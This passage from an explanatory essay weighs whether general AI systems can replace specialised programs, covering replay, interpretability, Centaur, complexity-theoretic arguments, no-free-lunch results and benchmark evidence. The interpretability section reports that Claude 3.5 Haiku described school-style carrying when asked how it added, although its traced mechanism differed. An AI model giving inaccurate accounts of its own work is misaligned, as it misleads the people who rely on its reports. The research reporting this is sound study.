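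Replay may solve a problem that brains share with artificial networks. When a network learns something new, the adjustments can wipe out what it knew before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that they first saw it in tiny networks over 35 years ago and still see it in large language models. In 1995 McNaughton and two psychologists, James McClelland and Randall O'Reilly, proposed that the hippocampus stores each experience quickly and then replays it to the cortex, mixed with others, so that the cortex can learn slowly without losing old knowledge.

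DeepMind used a similar method in the network that made it famous, which learned 49 Atari games from the pixels and the score. Consecutive moments in a game are nearly identical. If the ball in Breakout stays on the left of the screen for a while, a network that learns from each moment in order will adapt to the left and get worse on the right. DeepMind's program therefore kept its last million experiences and learned from small random samples of them. In the 2015 *Nature* article, the full system scored an average of 317 points on Breakout, compared with 10 when only this replay was removed.

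Hassabis and colleagues wrote in a 2017 review that theories of memory in the brain directly inspired this design. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had described "experience replay" in 1992, two years before Wilson and McNaughton published their recordings. His reason was practical. A robot's experiences are hard to obtain, so using each one only once is wasteful. The machine version is also cruder than the rat's, because it replays moments drawn at random instead of routes.

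Neuroscience probably did more here to persuade engineers that the idea was worth pursuing than to show them how to build it. That contribution is real, but much smaller than the engineering claim implies.

Replay also hasn't enabled language models to keep learning. Their adjustable values normally stay fixed while people use them. Sutton thinks the right algorithm could solve catastrophic forgetting. In the Sequoia Capital conversation, he proposes giving every connection its own learning rate, so that most connections barely change when a new example arrives, and regularly adding new units with random connections. He says he takes animals as an inspiration but not as a constraint.

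### How a language model adds

People who build capable machines without knowing how humans think don't know at first how the machines produce their answers either. Researchers have begun to find out by tracing what happens inside trained networks. Addition is a convenient case to study because everyone knows the method taught in school.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9, and traced which features influenced which others. They checked the result by suppressing features to see how the answer changed.

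Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 by running two calculations side by side. One works with rough sizes, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other uses only the final digits and looks up that 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5, much as a child remembers an entry in a times table. The model then combines the results to get the correct answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

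The model's method has a step for the final digits, as the school method does, but it involves no carrying. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, separately from learning to do addition through whatever adjustments reduced its errors.

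The final-digit feature was active in sums and also when the model predicted the year in a reference to a scientific journal, a task for which nobody had designed a component. The answer there depends on adding the volume number to the year before the journal began.

Other networks add differently. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network they had trained to add on a clock with 113 hours. On an ordinary clock, five hours after 9 is 2. The network turned each number into angles around a circle and combined the angles using trigonometric formulas. This method is exact, but primary schools don't teach it. Marr's point about the cash register applies here too, except that researchers can look inside the network to see how it adds.

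Tracing also bears on Sutton's claim that a system trained on what people say has no model of the world. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to change a square, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. So a network trained to predict sequences can form a model of the world that produced them, at least when that world is small and has strict rules.

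These methods remain incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues said their tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But the results still show that a model can get the same answer as a person in a different way, and that its own description of how it did so isn't reliable evidence, a caution that also applies to Sutton's grandmaster.

### Centaur and the human algorithm

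Some researchers have tried to use language models to study human thought directly. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published the best-known attempt, Centaur, in *Nature* in July 2025. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as plain text and retrained a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion adjustable values on them. The experiments covered more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices, and included gambling tasks, memory tests and games of exploration.

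They then tested Centaur on people whose choices it had not seen. On a suitable average, it assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made. The original Llama assigned 56 per cent, and the models psychologists had designed for each experiment assigned 57 per cent.

Binz and colleagues also changed the tasks. They replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, offered three options instead of the two in similar training experiments, and used a kind of logical reasoning problem that the training data lacked. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the original Llama in all three cases.

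Critics disputed what we can learn about the mind from this. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur's short-term memory and found that it could repeat as many as 256 digits, whereas people can usually repeat about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to give one fixed answer, and Centaur often kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions. It may therefore have relied partly on patterns in the choices themselves. For example, someone who has picked the left-hand machine six times will probably pick it again, and you can predict that without knowing what the game is.

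Olivia Guest makes a broader objection in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*. People made tide tables long before anyone knew what causes tides, and the tables don't explain the tides. Centaur likewise predicts human behaviour very well in certain laboratory tasks without explaining it, and its memory for digits shows that it doesn't use the human procedure.

A machine built without a theory of human thought may still help researchers find one, because it can show where a theory goes wrong. In one experiment, people chose between two products that several experts had rated. Binz and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 to suggest how people decide, and turned its suggestion into a simple formula. They then picked out the choices that Centaur, another language model, had predicted well and the formula had not. Those cases suggested that people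 combine two rules, following the majority of experts and trusting the best one, instead of using them in a fixed order. The revised formula predicted about as well as Centaur and a person can read it, though it covers only a very small part of human thought.

### A theorem against learning from examples

The Ingenia Theorem, van Rooij's argument that nobody can obtain human-like AI by learning from examples, depends on exactly how the task is defined. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has flawless records of what people do in different situations and may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The theorem assumes that human thinking is a computation, so a suitable program exists and the engineer only has to find it.

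The required standard is very low. Let s be a situation, B the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s the behaviours that a person might show in s. The program A has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here n is the length of the description of a situation. If there are 100 possible behaviours and a person might show 5 of them, guessing succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and the program has to beat that by a margin ε(n) that doesn't shrink too fast as situations get more complex. The method may fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either. Van Rooij and colleagues say that no method can do this in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

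The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive examples, each a string of digits labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which is true. This step relies on a hardness result that Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*.

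If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, we could give it the puzzle's examples, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. We could then test the program it produces on fresh examples, and repeat the process several times. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, and otherwise it probably doesn't. The method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts the puzzle's hardness.

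Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the gap in the proof to the phrase "as if". The puzzle's examples can follow almost any pattern, while human behaviour is highly structured. Recorded human chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. A method might learn very well from people but fail on the puzzle, and then no contradiction arises. Van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists already knew.

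Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs". Every line still works, so the proof would also imply that a machine can't learn to label the photographs AlexNet learned from, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

A defender might say that human behaviour includes arbitrary patterns, because a person with pen and paper can follow any procedure, such as an encryption scheme. Guerzhoy answers that the written working would then be part of the data, which could make the procedure much easier to learn. If the data leave out a secret key, nobody can predict the coded message, but we learn little about human thought from that. He doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is easy to learn, but proving that it is hard would first require a precise definition of "human-like".

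Centaur also poses a problem for how van Rooij and colleagues interpret their theorem, though it can't contradict the mathematics. They wrote that AI systems don't approximate human behaviour even to the low standard in the formula. A year later, Centaur predicted millions of human choices better than chance. They could fairly answer that laboratory games are simple situations, and that the theorem concerns situations as they grow more complex.

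The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 makes almost no difference to this dispute. Hirahara used randomised reductions to prove that the learning problem is NP-hard. The conclusion that no fast method exists then rests on the assumption that no fast algorithm, even a randomised one, solves NP-hard problems. This assumption is closely related to P ≠ NP and doesn't require the exponential time hypothesis.

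The new algorithm is also far from fast in the relevant sense. According to Computational Complexity, its running time for n variables is roughly 2 to the power of n × log log n / √(log n), apart from constants. With base-2 logarithms and the constants ignored, the multiplier on n is 1 for a problem with 65,536 variables, so there is no saving. The multiplier falls to a half only when the number of variables reaches 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

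The refutation removes one way of strengthening the theorem. NP-hardness alone doesn't establish how quickly the running time must grow. Van Rooij and colleagues wrote that realistic situations would need an "astronomical" amount of resources, and the exponential time hypothesis can no longer be used to support a claim like that. But the gap that Guerzhoy found existed before the refutation in October, and a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't close it.

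### An unnecessary condition

Doctors gave people aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed, in 1971, how it works, so they didn't need to know the mechanism to treat a headache. But we can't infer from that history how hard it would have been for someone who knew the mechanism to design aspirin.

The success of language models leaves the engineering claim untested too, because the claim is about what would happen once researchers knew the algorithms of human thought, and the people who built these models didn't know them. The models' success does refute the assumption that the science of the mind has to come before capable machines. The bottleneck for wide capability turned out to be data, computing and ideas about learning in general.

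Knowing the human algorithms could still be very useful. A thirteen-year-old has learned to talk from perhaps 100 million words and can keep learning without forgetting how to read. If neuroscientists found the algorithms that make this possible, engineers would have a good reason to build them, and the attempt could show how much of the work is engineering.

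## How general an intelligence can be

Premise 4 is that a machine built on the algorithms of human thought would be general. People use that word for three different abilities.

Programmability is the ability to run any program, which Turing's universal machine has. Unrestricted learning is the ability to learn any learnable task, given enough time, memory and data. Broad competence is the ability to do well, or soon learn to do well, across the tasks people care about, such as filing a tax return or diagnosing a rash.

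To replace specialised programs, a general intelligence needs only broad competence, not the ability to learn anything. A company could use it for payroll even if it could never learn to navigate by echoes like a bat. Human experts have the same kind of limit: a doctor is good at hundreds of things but could not memorise a long enough list of random numbers in a lifetime. Programmability is a third ability, and a laptop with no software has it without the other two. Much of the argument about general intelligence goes wrong because people prove a point about one of these abilities and apply it to another.

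### From an instruction to a new design

Premise 5 is that the system would take on new tasks without anyone rebuilding it. Task-specific redevelopment is a matter of degree. Suppose a company has a general assistant and wants it to handle travel expenses:

| What people have to supply | Example |
|---|---|
| An instruction | "Approve claims that follow the attached policy" |
| A few examples | Ten old claims with an accountant's decisions |
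| New tools or surrounding software | A connection to the accounts system, and a program that checks each payment |
| Further training | Thousands of old claims, which engineers use to adjust the model's values |
| A new design | A different kind of network, because the old one can't read receipts |

An instruction doesn't count as redevelopment, and a few examples hardly do. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, gives a reason to distinguish examples from further training. A model with fixed weights always turns the same input into the same predictions, and a prompt changes only the input. If the model responds identically to two birds' songs whatever else is in the prompt, no instruction to listen carefully will help it distinguish them, but retraining might. Step-by-step reasoning helps with a different problem,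 where the model already represents the distinction but uses it poorly. A separate birdsong program could also identify the bird, but then the general system would be relying on a specialised one.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI partly by whether the system must do a task straight away or may learn it first. This greatly affects how people would score. An apprentice electrician gets instructions, examples and tools, and then practises for three or four years, which changes connections in the brain. That counts as further training on the scale above, so if premise 5 ruled out further training, no human would count as general.

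But nobody has to design a new kind of lesson for the apprentice's brain. The apprentice learns by watching, asking questions and noticing mistakes, and could have learned to cook the same way. When a company retrains a model, engineers usually choose the data, decide how to score the answers and check the result. So a reasonable version of premise 5 allows instructions, examples and a period of learning that the system mostly manages for itself, with the sort of teaching a person would get. It doesn't allow software, training data or designs that people have to produce specially for the task.

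Redevelopment matters less when the result can be copied. If training one machine costs £1 million and 10,000 firms use copies of it, each firm's share is £100. This works well for common tasks but not for a task that only one firm has. Copying also doesn't favour general systems over specialised ones, since a payroll program is just as easy to copy.

If builders train one copy of a model as an electrician and another as an accountant, they have two specialised models rather than one general system. To get one model that can do both jobs, they have to combine the training without catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier skills as it learns new ones.

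### The General Problem Solver

The first serious attempt to put both claims into practice began in 1957, when Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver. They wanted it to solve problems the way people do. Students said their thoughts aloud while working on logic exercises, and the researchers compared the transcripts with the program's steps. The two often matched well, but not completely. For example, one student went back over earlier work and noticed a mistake, which the program had no way to do.

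The program mainly used means-ends analysis. It found a difference between the current state and the goal, then chose an action to reduce that difference. If something prevented the action, removing the obstacle became the new goal.

A puzzle has three pegs and two discs. The small disc sits on the big one on the left peg, and the goal is to move both to the right peg. You may move only one disc at a time and may never put the big disc on the small one.

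1. The most important difference is that the big disc is on the wrong peg, so the program tries to move it to the right. The small disc is in the way.
2. The new goal is to clear the small disc off the big one and keep the right peg free. The program moves the small disc to the middle.
3. It can now move the big disc to the right.
4. The only remaining difference is the small disc, which it moves to the right as well.

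With three discs the same method takes seven moves, because there are obstacles to removing the obstacles.

By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had applied the program to eleven kinds of problem, including the disc puzzle, some simple calculus and a puzzle about getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. The method stayed the same, but for each kind of problem people had to describe the objects and permitted moves, list the differences that mattered, and tell the program which were hardest to remove. In the disc puzzle, the tip to deal with the big disc first provides much of the solution. The program was general because it used one method for many tasks, but it needed considerable reworking for each and solved only fairly easy problems.

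In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun says that Newell and Simon didn't realise that searching for a solution is intractable most of the time. His example is finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. There are 181,440 possible trips through ten cities and about 60 million billion through twenty. This criticism is a little unfair, because means-ends analysis was meant to avoid trying every possibility. But it only does so if the differences between the current state and the goal are a good guide to what to do next. A doctor can list the differences between a sick patient and a healthy one and still not know which treatment would remove them.

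By 1977 Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, had instead concluded that a program's problem-solving power comes mainly from its specific knowledge, and only secondarily from its method of reasoning. In 1965 he and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had started Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of a molecule from measurements of its fragments. Even a formula as simple as 20 carbon atoms and 42 hydrogen atoms fits 366,319 different molecules. The team gave the program rules for discarding candidates, based on what chemists knew about how molecules break up.

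For some years the question seemed settled in favour of specialised programs. Companies built "expert systems" from rules used by doctors, geologists and engineers, and had to interview new experts for each field. Attempts to make machines gather their own knowledge went no better. In remarks published by Edge, Minsky says that every such "baby machine" reached a certain point and then weakened or even deteriorated.

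Feigenbaum's principle counts against a general method with almost no knowledge, such as the General Problem Solver, but it doesn't specify how a program should get its knowledge. A large language model has a great deal of specific knowledge about chemistry, although nobody interviewed a chemist and typed in the rules. Feigenbaum's view that knowledge matters most is therefore compatible with Sutton's view that machines should acquire it by general methods.

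### No free lunch

A general learner still needs some basis for drawing conclusions about cases it has not seen. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that no such basis is better than any other if every possible problem is equally likely. This is one of several results known as no-free-lunch theorems.

Two learners land on an imaginary island with red, blue and white berries. Each kind is either edible or poisonous, so there are eight possible islands. The learners find out about the red and blue berries and have to predict the white ones. One always guesses that white is the same as blue, and the other always guesses the opposite.

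| Red | Blue | White could be | "Same as blue" guesses | "Opposite of blue" guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edible | Edible | Either | Edible | Poisonous |
| Edible | Poisonous | Either | Poisonous | Edible |
| Poisonous | Edible | Either | Edible | Poisonous |
| Poisonous | Poisonous | Either | Poisonous | Edible |

Each row covers two islands, one where the white berries are edible and one where they are poisonous. Any guess is right on one of the two, so both learners are right on four islands out of eight. A cleverer rule wouldn't help, because the red and blue berries carry no information about the white ones. With more kinds of berry, every learner still gets 50 per cent on the kinds it hasn't seen, averaged over all possible islands.

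The result depends on treating all islands as equally likely. Suppose that on 90 per cent of islands the berries are all edible or all poisonous, and the other six arrangements share the remaining 10 per cent equally. Then "same as blue" is right 93 per cent of the time and "opposite of blue" 7 per cent. Preferring "same as blue" is an inductive bias, and it works because it matches a pattern in the islands.

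Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases...* that real problems from very different fields share a good deal of structure, so one learner can suit many of them. They are replying to the common argument that no-free-lunch theorems are a reason to build a special learner for each problem. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A few lines of code can print "yes, no" half a million times, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses would almost certainly have to contain the whole list. At most one list in 1,024 can be printed by a program even 11 bits shorter than the list, so nearly all the problems that Wolpert's theorem averages over are patternless.

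Researchers can check whether real data has structure by using a predictive model to compress it. A million yes-or-no labels take up a million bits. If a model gets 95 per cent of them right, recording its errors takes about 286,000 bits. If the model itself fits into another 100,000 bits, the total is well under half the original. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of real datasets this way and could reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels were random.

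Researchers turned tables of data, such as records of late flights and clicks on adverts, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The images had no meaningful spatial arrangement, but the networks still found patterns that held for new cases. The language model GPT-3 favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones, and so did untrained language models with random values. Neural networks favour simplicity even before training, and this seems to be useful in many fields.

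This is a good answer to the claim that every field needs its own learner. It isn't evidence that a general learner would match the best specialised one in each field, because knowing that simple patterns are common is much less useful than knowing chemistry. But the no-free-lunch theorem gives specialists no advantage either, since a berry expert also gets 50 per cent when averaged over all eight islands. An argument that specialists win needs a claim about which problems occur or how much a single system can learn.

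### An algorithm for every well-defined problem

There is an algorithm that needs no knowledge of any particular field and still solves any well-defined problem, in principle almost as fast as possible. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains how it works. The user supplies an exact specification of the answers, such as a slow program that always gets them right. The algorithm then does three things at once:

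- It spends a tenth of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for any which show that some program always gives the specified answers within a certain time limit.
- It spends another tenth working out what those limits are for the input in question.
- It spends the rest running whichever proven program has the lowest limit so far, and switches if a better one turns up.

Nobody needs to know the best program in advance. If there is an undiscovered fast way to multiply large tables of numbers, and a proof that it works, the algorithm will eventually find it. Hutter proved that the total time is at most

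5 × t(x) + d × s(x) + c

Here x is the input, t(x) is the proven time limit of the best program, and s(x) is the time it takes to calculate that limit, which is usually short. The numbers d and c don't depend on x. For large enough inputs, the algorithm therefore takes only about five times as long as the best program's limit.

The drawback is that c is enormous. If the shortest suitable proof is L bits long, Hutter estimates c at 40 × 2^(L + 1), multiplied by a factor that grows with L². A 1,000-bit proof is about 125 characters long, and most useful proofs are far longer. Even for a proof this short, c is more than 10³⁰² steps. A computer that had carried out a billion billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have done fewer than 10³⁶ steps.

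Jürgen Schmidhuber, who employed Hutter at the time, reports in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that Hutter could reduce the factor of 5 to almost 1. He adds that constants beyond 2⁵⁰⁰ make no sense in this universe, so the improvement has no practical value. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and says the theorem doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems. Writing a good wedding speech is one such problem, because nobody could give the algorithm an exact definition of a good one.

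Hutter's algorithm never needs redesigning for a new task, which makes it far more general than the General Problem Solver, but it has even less guidance about what to try first. The AI systems that proved new theorems in 2026 had learned in training which steps were likely to work, so they didn't go through all possible proofs in order. This learning made them less even-handed than Hutter's algorithm but far more useful.

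### When a generalist matches every specialist

Dalla Riva proved that knowing many fields need not make a system worse at each of them, even though it has to fit everything into one set of values. The theorem is about the distinctions a model keeps.

Suppose a model assesses used cars. The brakes may be good or worn, and so may the tyres, which makes four kinds of car. A generalist has to distinguish all four, but a brake specialist can treat cars with good and worn tyres alike. If half the cars have worn tyres and someone asks the specialist about tyres, it can do no better than give each answer a probability of 50 per cent. By the measure used to train language models, its error is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. A model that distinguished good tyres from worn ones could reduce this error to 0. Dalla Riva calls the extra error from lost distinctions the excess loss.

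The theorem applies to a model whose excess loss is exactly zero over an equal mixture of all the tasks. Because excess loss can't be negative, the average is zero only if the loss on each task is zero, so this generalist matches every specialist. It also beats any specialist on a mixture of questions that includes distinctions the specialist has lost.

Assuming "exactly zero" excess loss is a very strong assumption. With 100 tasks like the one about tyres, an average excess loss of 0.0069 could mean a tiny error on every task, or perfect results on 99 tasks and pure guessing on the last. In the second case, a customer who cared only about the last task would much prefer a specialist. Dalla Riva also shows that a model too small to keep all the distinctions can't reach zero, and that pressure to stay simple tends to remove the distinctions that help least in training. Those distinctions may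 matter in the rare cases that people consult a specialist about.

The theorem also assumes that the model makes the best possible use of every distinction it has kept, and doesn't cover costs. Dalla Riva tested parts of the theory on very small language models, where the quantities could be checked directly, and doesn't claim to model the largest systems.

In practice, either a specialised or a general model can perform better. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a robot-control model trained on 12 tasks did better on them than a model trained on all 100. But in *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a large general model beat a specialised biology model trained on the same underlying data.

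### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the public argument that followed. LeCun said that people use the term for human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. One of his examples was chess, which he said people are bad at because they don't have enough memory to explore the possible sequences of moves.

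Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter defined universal intelligence in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals in all computable environments. Hassabis was making a weaker claim, that a brain could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He added that it was amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, as well as science and the Boeing 747.

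In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis concedes that any finite system must be specialised to some degree, since no practical system can escape the no-free-lunch theorem and be optimised for every possible task at once. For him, the key point is the brain's potential to learn almost anything, especially with tools.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, answered in 2026 that people have neither universal intelligence nor general intelligence in Hassabis's sense. They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its limited memory, time and attention let people handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They think we don't notice our blind spots because we can't perceive them.

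A rough calculation supports them. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer to every combination of 50 yes-or-no facts has to cover about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ combinations. If a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and each stores one byte, it holds 8 × 10¹⁴ bits, which is too little to store nearly any of these rules. But nearly all of them are also patternless, like the islands in Wolpert's average, and nobody has any use for them. LeCun is right that human learning is restricted in practice, but this hardly affects broad competence.

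The chess examples are also weaker than they look. A cheap device that beats nearly everyone at chess is a problem for premise 6, as Deep Blue was, but it doesn't make its owner any less general. Hassabis's other example, the 747, was the work of thousands of specialists trained for different jobs. People seem most general as a society, where each person learns a few things and relies on others for the rest. A machine could do something similar by training copies of itself for different tasks.

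LeCun and Hassabis disagree less about what machines will be able to do than their exchange suggests. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, including those of the greatest scientists. One test he proposes is whether a system that knows only what people knew in 1910 could come up with general relativity. Most specialised programs do work that doesn't require such discoveries, so a system could fail this test and still replace many of them.

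The more important disagreement is about whether one system should do everything. Goldfeder and colleagues write that the same AI should not fold both our proteins and our laundry. They argue that a system with limited resources will do better at one task if it doesn't have to divide them among several, and that training a network on several tasks can make it worse when the tasks require conflicting changes to its weights. They cite AlphaFold as an example of what concentrating on one problem can achieve. They accept Sutton's bitter lesson, but distinguish knowing about a field from concentrating on it. They say builders may need to know less and less about proteins, while still doing best with a system that works only on proteins.

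The argument about resources is persuasive when tasks have little in common. When tasks overlap, learning one can make the next easier to learn, as a Spanish speaker finds with Italian, and Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge this. They also allow that a single system might match the protein specialist if it specialised internally, for example by sending each input to a different part of the network. Many large language models already work this way, and Dalla Riva treats such a network as a single fixed system because the input alone determines which parts are used. Specialisation inside a system does not prevent it from replacing several programs.

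Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. This is close to premise 4, except that it allows further training. LeCun likewise hopes for generic models that researchers train on a wide range of data and then adjust for a particular experiment.

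How far this would support the replacement claim depends on whether engineers or the system itself would adapt it to new tasks. If engineers had to prepare data and run the training for every task, the result would be a cheaper way to make specialised programs. If the system could train itself to predict how proteins fold, then train itself to do laundry, and keep both skills, Goldfeder and colleagues might call it a collection of specialists, but its owner would need only one system for both tasks.

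## General systems compared with specialised ones, field by field

An ice-cream shop forecasts its sales with a small program, and the owner tries a general AI model instead. Both forecasts are off by about 10 per cent on an average day. The program learned from one year of sales and runs in a second on an old laptop, while the general model needed three years of sales and a data centre. In a heatwave, the program's error might rise to 40 per cent and the general model's to only 15 per cent.

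Whether the general model can replace the program depends on what the owner means by "replace". Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, reviewed 186 papers that bear on whether language models can take over from specialised ones, and separated eight senses of the word:

| Sense | What it asks about the general model | Rezaee's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Are its answers as accurate? | Sometimes, when there are very few examples to learn from |
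| Statistical | Can it learn from as little data? | Not established |
| Computational | Can it be as accurate with as little computing? | No |
| Robustness | Does it cope as well with altered or unfamiliar inputs? | No |
| Structural | Does it use the pattern that the specialised model has built in? | No |
| Practical | Is it as cheap and fast, and does it know as well when it may be wrong? | No |
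| Universal | Does it work on many kinds of task without a redesign? | Partly |
| Orchestration | Can it direct specialised models well? | Yes, increasingly |

The universal sense is close to premise 5, that the system would take on new tasks without anyone rebuilding it. Premise 6 depends on several of the other senses at once, because an accurate answer is no use to a customer if it arrives too late.

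Rezaee also judges replacement more strictly than premise 6 requires, counting it only if the language model works out the answer itself as it processes the text. If the model writes a short program to find the answer or passes the data to another model, Rezaee calls that orchestration. The shop owner probably wouldn't mind how the model got the answer.

### Mathematics

General systems overtook specialised ones within a year at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In July 2024 DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's problems. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, and AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaProof had been trained on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean.

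AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof then took up to three days to solve a problem, whereas students have nine hours for all six. AlphaGeometry 2, which specialises in geometry, solved its problem in 19 seconds, so a specialised system can be very hard to beat on speed.

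In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold, with language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English within the students' time limit. OpenAI described its model as experimental and general-purpose. Google DeepMind had given its Gemini model extra training on proofs, a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems. This took more preparation than writing an instruction, but far less than designing AlphaProof. The problems change every year, so the seven-point difference is only a rough measure of progress.

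Research problems are a better test, because nobody can have practised on the answers. Google DeepMind's system Aletheia had the best result in the first round of First Proof, in February 2026, solving six of ten unpublished problems. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), one part of Aletheia writes a proof and another checks it in ordinary language and sends back any flaws it finds. In the October round, the software built around GPT-6 Astra helped it solve two more of the ten new problems. Any branch of mathematics can use the method of writing a proof and then checking it, so adding software of this kind hardly counts against premise 5.

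The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved with AI in November 2026. The minimum spanning tree algorithm from the same month is more useful evidence on premise 5, because its main ideas came from GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model that the public can also use to write letters or fix code. A general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI had already disproved a conjecture that spring, as daily.dev's *Google I/O showed how the path for AI-driven science is shifting* mentions.

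General models can now do mathematics accurately, but mathematicians still rely on Lean, a specialised proof checker, for robustness. A person may need weeks to find a plausible but wrong step in a proof written in English, whereas Lean rejects wrong steps automatically. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, told Google DeepMind that automatic checking will have to combine Lean's certainty with reasoning in ordinary language.

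### Games without instructions and freelance work

Developers prepare their models for mathematics, but the ARC Prize Foundation designed its test ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to be unfamiliar. It consists of small game-like worlds without instructions, so the player has to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. People could solve every world, while the leading models scored less than 1 per cent.

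By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent. ARC Prize verified the result, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3 per cent, below the 79 per cent that Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports for Claude Fable 5.2.

A test setup is the program that shows the model what is happening and sends its moves back to the game. How far adapting the setup counts as task-specific redevelopment depends on what people adapted it to. If they fitted it to the model once and then used it for every game, the adaptation isn't task-specific, because the model still has to play each different game itself. If they also fitted it to the test, some of the last 30 points come from their work rather than the model's ability. The standard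 figure is therefore safer evidence for premise 5, and it is still more than seventy times the best score in March. The game worlds may also have become more familiar to the models, since developers had eight months to train them on similar games.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to ordinary work. It tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as animating a product, drawing up an architectural plan or making a small video game. Half of the projects took a professional more than about eleven hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a client would find its result at least as good as the professional's.

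In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The same model works on both animations and floor plans without being redesigned, so these results are good evidence for premise 5.

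The index is weaker evidence for premise 6. It compares agents with human professionals, because no specialised program can work from a client's brief for both jobs. An agent that makes an animation may use the same animation software as the freelancer, in which case it hasn't replaced that software. A client who gets an acceptable result two times in five also still has to check every result.

People also have to supply less for each new kind of work than they used to. According to Google DeepMind, developers of early agents wrote long, detailed instructions for planning and using tools, which often stopped working well when the underlying model changed. Scientists now write "skills", often plain text files describing how an agent should do a task and what it should produce. A biologist, for example, might write down the tricks for getting a simulation to run properly. Such a file is a long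 instruction rather than a new design, although someone still has to know the tricks.

### Time series

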